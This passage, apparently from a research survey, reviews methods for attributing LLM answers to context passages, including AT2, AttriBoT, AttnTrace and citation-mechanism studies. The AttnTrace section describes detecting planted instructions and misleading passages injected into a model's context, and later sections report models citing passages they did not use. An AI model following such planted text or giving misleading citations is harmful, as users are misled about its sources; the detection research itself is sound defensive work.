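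Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. For both models, AT2 beat averaged attention and a gradient method on the top-5 drop and the LDS. It did about as well as ContextCite did with many ablations per answer, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention was again quite inaccurate.

The heads with large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This may help explain why averaging hurts Phi more, since an average gives equal weight to layers that contribute little to attribution.

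AT2 also traced DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's final answers back to sentences in the reasoning the model writes before answering, and again did better than averaged attention.

These results are good evidence that attention weights contain enough information to predict influence, if we know which heads to use. They don't show that each head's weights explain the output. A head can get a large coefficient because it attends to relevant text, even if the model would give the same answer with that head disabled. AT2 also learns its coefficients from influence measured by ablation, so it uses attention to predict ablation results and still relies on ablation as the standard.

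Because the method adds up separate scores, it also can't represent an answer that depends on two passages together, such as BART's sentence about Atherton. As in translation, the model computes attention before it selects a word, so the weights may also reflect candidate words that it didn't produce.

Training on correlations also limits what AT2's scores show. AT2 calculates the correlation separately for each example, and doubling all the scores in an example doesn't change it. The scores therefore compare the sources of one answer with each other, but they aren't trained to show how much the answer depended on the context as a whole.

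### What attention saves

Training AT2 takes about as much computation as 64,000 forward passes, each a single run of the model over a text. After that, attributing a response takes less than half the time of one forward pass. ContextCite needs at least 32 passes for every response, so AT2 takes less computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses.

Efficient attention implementations in current systems, such as FlashAttention, calculate the weights in small blocks and never store them all, so AT2 has to recompute the ones it needs. The timing above includes this recomputation.

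Ablation can also be much cheaper than it first appears. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, start from leave-one-out scores, which require a separate pass for each source. They speed up the calculation in three main ways:

- They reuse stored calculations for the text before the removed source, which saves about half the work.
- They remove whole paragraphs first and test individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping two paragraphs reduces the number of passes from 101 to 32, and many of those are over a shorter text.
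- They measure the effect in a smaller model of the same family, using the answer from the large one.

Combining these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, so that it ran 30 times faster than generating the response. Its estimates were still closer to the large model's exact leave-one-out scores than the estimates from earlier attribution methods were. The paragraph shortcut assumes that a paragraph's effect is close to the sum of its sentences' effects, and the two had a correlation of 0.97 on HotpotQA. Attention's speed is therefore a weaker reason to use it than when the alternative required a full pass for every sentence.

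### Pruning the context on HotpotQA

HotpotQA mixes the two passages needed for each question with irrelevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had each model answer with all the passages, kept the passages that AT2 rated most influential for that answer, then had the model answer again. Across 4,000 questions, this raised the F1 score more than pruning with averaged attention or with 32 ablations per question. AT2 may have beaten the ablations because it learned from thousands of examples, while 32 ablations for a single question give a noisy estimate.

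The gain is useful in practice but doesn't measure faithfulness directly. As the ContextCite study explains, a model can answer wrongly because it relied on the wrong passages or because irrelevant text distracted it from the right ones. Keeping the most influential passages helps only with distraction, because a perfectly faithful method would keep the wrong passages whenever the model had relied on them. The AT2 coefficients in this experiment also came from training on HotpotQA, so the gain doesn't show how well they would work on a new task.

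### When passages compete for attention

In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use attention to find text that someone has planted in the context to make a model give a particular answer. They identify two problems with averaging attention weights over a passage.

Averaging attention over all the tokens in a passage can understate the passage's importance, because most of the attention falls on a few tokens, often punctuation. Suppose an important 100-token passage has five tokens with a weight of 0.02 and 95 with a weight of 0.0001. Its average is 0.0011, slightly lower than that of an irrelevant passage where every token has a weight of 0.0012. AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights in each passage, which gives 0.02 for the important passage and 0.0012 for the irrelevant one.

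Wang and colleagues suspect that the model uses these punctuation tokens to gather information from the sentence. If so, the tokens differ from the sinks with near-zero value vectors in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's translation model, and discarding them would lose useful evidence.

The other problem is that passages leading to the same answer split attention between them. If $m$ tokens have identical keys, the softmax gives them equal weights, so none can exceed $1/m$. Wang and colleagues prove a similar limit for tokens whose keys are close but not identical. They also found that the highest weight on planted text fell as they added more planted passages to a context of fixed length.

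AttnTrace draws a random 40% of the passages and measures the attention they receive with the original answer in place. It repeats this 30 times and averages the results. If five of 50 passages are planted, a draw contains two of them on average, so attention is split among fewer of them.

Each method named five passages, and the table shows its precision, the share of those five that had been planted. The model was Llama-3.1-8B. The first three datasets used documents with planted instructions. These documents averaged more than 10,000 words, and the researchers cut them into 100-word segments. In the other three datasets, there were five misleading passages among 50 search results. TracLLM, an earlier method from the same group, searches for influential passages by combining several kinds of ablation.

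| Method | MuSiQue | NarrativeQA | QMSum | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Removing one passage | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Showing only one passage | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
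| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. Recall, the share of planted passages found, equaled precision because five passages were planted and each method selected five. AttnTrace took about 8 seconds per answer and TracLLM took 135, while averaged attention took less than one second. On the datasets with planted instructions, AttnTrace was also much faster than TracLLM but only slightly more precise, if at all.

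Planted text is an unusual target. Removing one passage at a time measures influence directly, but it did very badly because the model could still produce the same answer from the other four. The model may also have relied on only one or two of the five passages. A method that named just those would then be faithful but score poorly.

Wang and colleagues provide some causal evidence. On Natural Questions, with three misleading passages planted per question, the model gave the planted answer 49% of the time. After they removed the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, this fell to 4%, about the same as with no planted text. Those five passages therefore included the ones responsible, but this doesn't test how AttnTrace ranked them within the five.

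Another result makes it doubtful that finding planted text depends on faithful attention. Wang and colleagues couldn't read the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, so they fed GPT-5's answers to Llama-3.1-8B and used Llama's weights. On Natural Questions, AttnTrace found 97% of the planted passages both for GPT-5's answers and for Llama's own. Llama's attention played no part in producing GPT-5's answers, so it can locate text that matches an answer whether or not it shows how the answer was produced.

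AttnTrace removes some passages from the context before it reads most of the weights, even when it uses the model that wrote the answer. It measures how much attention a passage would get with fewer other passages present, so its success doesn't show that the weights from the original run explained the answer well.

### Attribution in documents with images

A statement about a report may come from a chart, but the retrieval score can't find heads that use images, because an image has no words for the model to repeat. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the relevant text or image with material of the same size from another document, and measures how much each head's attention to that place falls. Suppose one head's attention falls from 0.3 to 0.1, while another's stays at 0.4. The second head attends more to the evidence, but evidently because of where the evidence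 is, so the method prefers the first.

Tran and colleagues used 90 labelled examples to choose eight of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-VL-30B. To find the sources for an answer, their method averages the attention of those heads and uses learned thresholds to decide whether to cite a stretch of text, one or more images, or both. The table gives F1 scores on 608 questions about long documents. "Best prompting" is the highest F1 score for each kind of evidence when the researchers asked the same model for citations.

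| Method | Text | Images | Text and images together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompting | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.562 |
| Heads chosen by attention to the evidence | 0.595 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
| Heads chosen by replacing the evidence | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |

Choosing heads by how they responded when the evidence changed made almost no difference for text but helped with images. On text alone, TracLLM scored higher, at 0.712. Attribution with the selected heads took about 2 seconds, while asking the model directly about the whole document took about 16.

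These scores measure whether attention finds the known evidence, not whether the evidence influenced the model. Another model wrote the questions and answers from chosen passages and images, and Qwen3-VL only read the finished answers. Qwen3-VL's attention can match an answer to its evidence, as Llama's did for GPT-5's answers, without explaining how the other model produced the answer.

### Do the same heads work for every task?

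Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 doesn't need new coefficients for each new task, which makes it much more useful. Coefficients trained on Dolly 15k, a general collection of instructions, worked about as well as coefficients trained on each test dataset. For written reasoning, general coefficients trained on problems in law, logic and mathematics worked well on opinion questions about global issues.

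Wang and colleagues suspect that the important heads vary by task. In their tests, AT2 beat plain averaging on all three datasets with planted instructions but lost to it on all three with misleading passages. If AT2's learned weights transferred perfectly between tasks, they should do at least as well as equal weights on every dataset.

The results conflict less directly than the conclusions do. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' general training used Dolly examples of summarization, information extraction and question answering. These didn't come from the test datasets, but they covered the same kinds of task. Neither type of training involved planted text.

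Factors other than the choice of heads could also explain Wang and colleagues' results. AT2 adds up attention over a passage, which favors longer passages, while their plain average divides by the number of tokens. The 100-word segments in the first three datasets are about the same length, but search results can vary in length, and AT2 lost only on datasets made up of search results.

The two studies also measure different things on some of the same datasets. On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 predicted the effects of ablations better than averaging did, while Wang and colleagues found it worse at locating planted passages. The studies therefore differ in their tests as much as in their tasks. Training AT2 on examples with planted passages and dividing its scores by passage length would show how much of the gap comes from the heads.

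Tran and colleagues provide some independent evidence. When they chose attention heads and thresholds using another dataset, MCiteBench, the F1 score for text rose from 0.596 to 0.654, while the score for images fell from 0.776 to 0.706 and the combined score fell from 0.582 to 0.526. All three scores were still higher than when the same model was asked to cite from the full document. The thresholds changed along with the heads, so either could have caused the differences.

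The type of evidence made a clearer difference. The highest-ranked heads for text and for images were mostly different, and one of the best for text was the worst for images. The two lists overlapped more when Tran and colleagues included more heads, and the same pattern appeared in three other models. Heads therefore seem to transfer fairly well between ordinary text tasks, but less well when the evidence takes another form. It is still unclear whether planted text is different enough to need its own heads.

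### How much of the input a test keeps

Some differences between attribution methods come from how much text a test removes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that uses each word's score as the probability of keeping it. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 keep 1.8 of three words on average, while scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 keep only 0.6, although both sets rank the words identically. The higher scores may look more faithful just because the model gets more of the text.

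One test of an explanation is whether the words it keeps preserve the model's output. On IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores got 0.132 on this test and attention from the last layer got 0.052. Taken at face value, random scores explained the model more than twice as well as attention, but they also kept more words, an average of 80 compared with 17.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to one power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95%. The top-k drop already avoids the problem by removing the same number of sources for every method, but a method that favours long sentences still removes more text. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, AT2 also beat averaging when each source was a single token, so length can't explain its advantage.

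The corrected test also allows a comparison across tasks using the same models and layer. Huang and Chan used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The table shows how far attention scored above random, as a range across the two models. Negative numbers mean it scored below random. Besides the sentiment datasets IMDb and SST, the table includes BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), TellMeWhy (explanations of events in stories) and WikiBio (writing biographies).

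| Dataset | Keeping high-scoring words | Removing high-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 0.05 to 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| SST | 0.04 to 0.14 | −0.13 to −0.02 |
| BoolQ | 0.05 | −0.31 to 0.07 |
| TellMeWhy | 0.08 to 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.13 |
| WikiBio | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.12 |

When the test kept the high-scoring words, attention did better than random scores on every dataset, and its advantage was not consistently larger for generation than for classification. When the test removed those words, attention did better than random scores for both models on the two generation tasks, but worse for both on SST. These results modestly support a task effect, but the differences are small, and the last layer's attention may not be representative, given how much the choice of heads mattered for AT2.

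## Whether an attributed or cited passage was used

An attribution method can identify a passage that supports the answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it. This happens easily when the model learned the answer in training and the retrieved passage only repeats it. A reader who checks the passage will find that it confirms the answer, but won't know whether the model used it. This matters most when a document changes, because a model that relies on its training may keep giving the old answer.

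### Support, attention and dependence

A passage supports an answer if it gives a reader good reason to believe the answer. The model attends to the passage if its attention heads give the passage large weights while the model generates the answer. The answer depends on the passage if changing or removing the passage would change the answer.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model can answer "Canberra" without being given a passage. The first two rows of the table use a passage that states this fact, and the other two use less helpful passages.

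| Passage | What the model does | Support | Attention | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Recalls the answer while its heads attend mostly to the start marker | Yes | No | No |
| "Canberra is the capital of Australia" | Attends to the passage but would answer "Canberra" anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
| A description of wineries near Canberra | Attends to the word "Canberra" while writing it from memory | No | Yes | No |
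| "Sydney is Australia's largest city" | Moves "Sydney" into the vectors of the question, then reads it from there and answers "Sydney" | No | No | Yes |

Information does seem to take indirect routes like the one in the last row. In a test from *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026), the prompt gives a dog's name as Pepper and then asks for it. Blocking the answer's direct attention to "Pepper" removed about 59% of what the context contributed, and only when the block covered layers 23 to 27. The paper concludes that the rest reached the answer through other tokens. But each block covered only five layers, so some of the rest could have come from direct attention in the other layers.

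Attention can also cover much more text than the answer needs. *Learning What Matters* (2026) divided the context into 32 blocks and found that it took 13 to 15 of them to account for 90% of the attention at the answer, although the answer needed only about 1.5 on average. The 90% threshold is high, so the blocks with the most attention may still have been the ones the answer needed. *Attention Reveals More Than Tokens* (2025) found that models attended strongly to facts that never appeared in their written reasoning. This is weaker evidence that models attend to text they don't use, because a model can use a fact without writing it down.

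### Why removing the passage may change little

Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 with the passage and 0.97 without it. The passage's influence is log(0.99/0.97), or 0.02. If the question were about an obscure town and removing the passage lowered the answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.05, the influence would be 2.99.

The score of 0.02 correctly measures the effect of removing the passage, but it doesn't show whether the model used the passage when it was present. The model may have answered from memory both times, or it may have taken the answer from the passage and relied on memory only after the passage was removed.

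When *Learning What Matters* put several copies of the evidence in the prompt, masking any one of them no longer changed the answer. Knowledge in the model's weights has the same effect as an extra copy, and it remains even after researchers remove every copy from the prompt.

### Attribution when the model knows the answer

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) controlled what the models had memorized by training Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models further on one collection of cybersecurity documents and withholding a second. Without any context, Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had learned the material.

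Trinh and colleagues' dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 questions, each with six relevant passages, three from each of two collections. They compared four attribution methods. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM rely on removing text, while TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the context. None of the four uses attention weights, so the study doesn't show how well attention-based methods would have performed.

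Trinh and colleagues first checked whether each method ranked the passages in the same order before and after the extra training. Their measure of agreement is 1 for identical rankings and gives most weight to the top ranks. The scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average roughly 0.3 by the measure's formula, so some of the rankings had little in common.

They count this as a failure because they expect a passage that helps with the answer to keep its score even when the model can answer without it. That expectation suits scores meant to show support, but a score for influence should fall when the model can answer without the passage, as the scores from the three removal methods did after training. The changed rankings are therefore partly what an accurate measure of influence would produce, and a low score does not show that the passage is irrelevant.

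TokenShapley's scores changed only slightly. Like those scores, attention weights come from inside the model and not from the probability of the answer, so they might also stay high after the model has learned a fact. If they did, they would be useful for finding relevant passages but misleading about whether the answer depended on them.

The second test measured whether the scores could show which passages came from the training collection. A relevant passage with a low score counted as something the model already knew. Equal numbers of passages came from inside and outside the collection, so guessing would be right half the time, and the best result was 52%. The test was very hard for removal methods because Trinh and colleagues included only questions that the trained model answered correctly with no context, which meant the model didn't need any of the six passages. The labels also recorded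 where a passage came from, not whether the model had used it.

Without the extra training, the original Qwen3-32B kept all the accuracy it had gained from the full context when given only TracLLM's top three passages. Removing those three passages eliminated only 44% of that gain, because the remaining passages or the model's own knowledge could partly replace them.

The scores that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to test AT2 have the same limitation, because they also measure what happens when text is removed.

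### Changing the fact instead of removing it

Another test is to replace the fact in the passage with a false one instead of removing it, then ask the question again, so that the model has to choose between two answers. If the passage now says that Australia's capital is Sydney, a model that answers "Sydney" is following the passage, and one that still answers "Canberra" is relying on memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took numbers, mostly years, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, and changed them in the passages. When they changed the start of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two passages for it. But when they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the model answered 1967.

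Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The share rose with size among the Qwen models, from 1.2% at 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion, but Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same percentage as for claims that followed the passages.

These rates depend on how believable the false date is. Qwen2.5-7B kept its original answer in 4.6% of cases when the false date was two to five years off, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model that keeps its answer when the date is absurd may well have relied on the passage when the date was correct, so the smallest change best indicates how often the model normally relies on the passage.

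Small oversights in the editing can affect the results. When the researchers first ran the test, they left the passage titles unchanged, and the rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 18.7%. Some of the answers that seemed to come from memory could have come from a title.

Qwen2.5-7B could state the facts in 220 claims without any passages, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them, or 87%. A model that knows an answer may therefore still take it from the passage, and a score based on removing the passage would not show this.

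Abbas and colleagues also tested whether ten measures, including one of their own, could identify which claims came from the model's memory without further editing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, removing one passage at a time scored 0.54 to 0.67, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. The best measures compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. These measures mostly detect whether the model already knew the number, not whether it used that knowledge. The researchers mention attention-based methods but did not test any.

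Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models that answer from memory picking citations that agree with their answers. That is a good reason to expect such checks to fail in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the edited passages no longer contained the model's number. The software evidently missed a contradiction between two dates.

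### What a conflict says about the original answer

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of test in *The Attribution Blind Spot* but are more cautious about what it can establish. A model may answer "Paris" both with and without a passage that names Paris. Changing the city in the passage to "Rome" shows whether the model follows changed evidence, but not where the original "Paris" came from, because the conflict may change how the model weighs its sources.

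The experiment used questions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered from memory, with different versions of the passage. The table shows which answer the model gave to 113 of the questions.

| Passage | Answer from memory | Answer from passage | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | 99.1% (both sources give this answer) | – | 0.9% |
| Names a different answer | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| The same, in other words | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
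| The same, with its words shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Contains evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

Paraphrasing the passage made little difference and shuffling its words halved its effect, so the model was responding to the passage's meaning and not just to the presence of a name. But the model still followed the shuffled passage almost a third of the time, and a name that draws attention but adds no useful information could have a similar effect. On another dataset, the same model followed the conflicting passage 94% of the time. How much a model relies on memory or context therefore depends on the questions as well as on the model.

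ContextCite predicted these choices fairly well, scoring 0.87, compared with 0.51 on the same scale in the study by Abbas and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that Yu and colleagues used a single passage, while Abbas and colleagues used five. Several of the five could contain the same false date, so removing one left others to support the answer.

### Reading the source from the model's internal state

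Editing the passage may change the situation being studied, so researchers might instead detect the answer's source from the model's internal vectors as it answers the original question. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to do this.

They needed examples where only one source was available. They took thousands of names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could supply each name without its passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to use memory. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to use the passage. They then asked the model to complete a sentence with the name and recorded the model's vectors.

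On new examples from three models, the probes reached F1 scores of up to 0.96. A classifier given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain some but not most of the probes' success. The simplest probe that combined several layers transferred to two other sets of questions with at least 92% accuracy.

In the training data, the answer appeared in the text of every example labelled as context and of none labelled as memory. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the answer is in the prompt, rather than whether the model used it. Brink and colleagues checked this with questions the model could answer from memory. With an irrelevant passage in the prompt, the probe correctly attributed 92% of the answers to memory. When the irrelevant passage happened to contain the answer, accuracy fell to 72%, and a more complex probe fell to 54%.

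When the model knew the answer and a relevant passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. In a very different test, Qwen2.5-7B followed an edited passage for 87% of the facts it knew, though the similarity between the figures is probably a coincidence. Both results suggest that these models usually use the passage even when they could answer without it. But nobody knows which of the answers the probe labeled really came from the passage, and the probe's bias toward matching words would raise its figure.

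### Predicting a choice and changing it

Yu and colleagues compared Llama's internal vectors when a passage agreed with the model's memory and when it conflicted. The size of the difference was a much better predictor of which answer Llama would choose (a score of 0.96) than the position along the direction in which the differences varied most (0.59).

The order reversed when the researchers tried to change the model's choice. Without changing the prompt, they pushed the vectors along that main direction, which switched 24 of 110 Llama answers and 20 of 100 Qwen2.5-7B answers from memory to the passage. Pushes of the same strength that used only the size of the difference switched none. When the researchers also specified whether to push towards memory or the passage, these pushes switched 18 answers but did much more damage to answers where the two sources agreed.

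The effect of pushes towards the passage also depended on the layer. The table shows how far they shifted the model's preference between the two answers, in log-probability per token.

| Layers changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Late | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The effects in the early layers were indistinguishable from zero, which is one more reason to be wary of averaging attention over all layers.

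AT2 uses attention only to predict the effects of ablation, which does not show that attention controls the output. Showing that requires changing the attention itself.

### How a model decides to add a citation

Citations in a model's answer appear to show directly where its claims came from. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined what makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a citation. They asked the model each of a set of short factual questions from the PopQA dataset twice, once with a document containing the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

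Their method, activation patching, copies an internal vector from one run into the other and measures how far the model's behaviour moves. Here the behaviour is the choice after the answer between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. If $d$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for those two tokens, the effect of a patch is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

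Suppose $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises $d$ to 1, the patch restores half of the difference.

Many attention heads and feed-forward networks contributed to citation, mostly in the middle layers. One head in layer 15 seemed essential, since replacing its output with that from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour. But restoring a single head usually brought back only 10–30%, apparently because citation requires several signals together.

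Citation seems to begin with matching names. An early component changes the vector for "Uganda" in the document, which in turn affects the vector for "Uganda" in the question. Patching that second vector could restore or break the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model's vector for the answer itself was not among the most decisive sites. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation may come from a shortcut parallel to answering, so a model could recall "Kampala" from memory and cite the document because it mentions Uganda.

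Their design can't fully establish this. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so the model could tell them from the relevant ones by matching the name alone. Testing it with a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would show whether it checks more than the name. The researchers also describe late layers as gathering the relevant signals at the last token of the answer, which makes it harder to tell how separate the two processes are. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not compare the two processes directly.

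*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) gives independent evidence that citations can follow surface wording. Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead.

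Adding four words moved the citation in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following an instruction to cite the passages, since one of them did contain the added words. In most cases the citation didn't move, so wording is only part of what determines it.

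### Strengthening the citation components

Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations on PopQA by amplifying the components they had found. Weakening the components removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations. But across the whole dataset, amplification also slightly increased citations of irrelevant documents. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites more than how well it detects whether it used a document.

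The effect transferred only weakly to HotpotQA, where each question needs several documents. An answer's citations counted as strictly correct if they included all the necessary documents and no others. Amplification raised the share of answers meeting this standard from 0.001 to 0.024 across 6,808 questions, a large relative gain, but almost all answers still failed. Some may have failed only because they used "from Document 1" instead of brackets. Answer accuracy also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which is surprising if the components affect only citation.

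These results all come from one eight-billion-parameter model, and the search for components used single short documents. In longer documents, names recur in many places, so matching them would be less reliable and the model may rely on something else. The patching replaced the heads' entire outputs, so it doesn't show whether those heads gave the cited document high attention weights.

### What a high attention score permits

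A high attention score on a passage is a good reason to read that passage first. If the score comes from heads chosen for retrieval, the passage probably contains words or facts related to the question or the answer. The reader can then judge whether it supports the answer. But the score alone, whether high or low, doesn't establish whether the model got its answer from that passage.

The easiest further check is to ask the question without any of the retrieved passages. If the answer changes, it depended on something in them, and removing passages singly and in groups can narrow down which. If the answer stays the same, removing passages won't reveal much more, and the next step is to replace the fact with a plausible alternative everywhere it appears, including titles. If the model then answers with the new fact, it was able to use the passage and relied on it over memory, at least in the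 edited version.

To connect this with attention, researchers would have to block the chosen heads from attending to the edited passage and check whether the model returns to its original answer. They should test answers the model knows and answers it doesn't separately, because masking retrieval heads barely affected Mistral's short answers but did affect its written reasoning. If blocking the chosen heads restored the original answer and blocking other heads did not, the chosen heads' attention would be part of the reason the model followed the passage.
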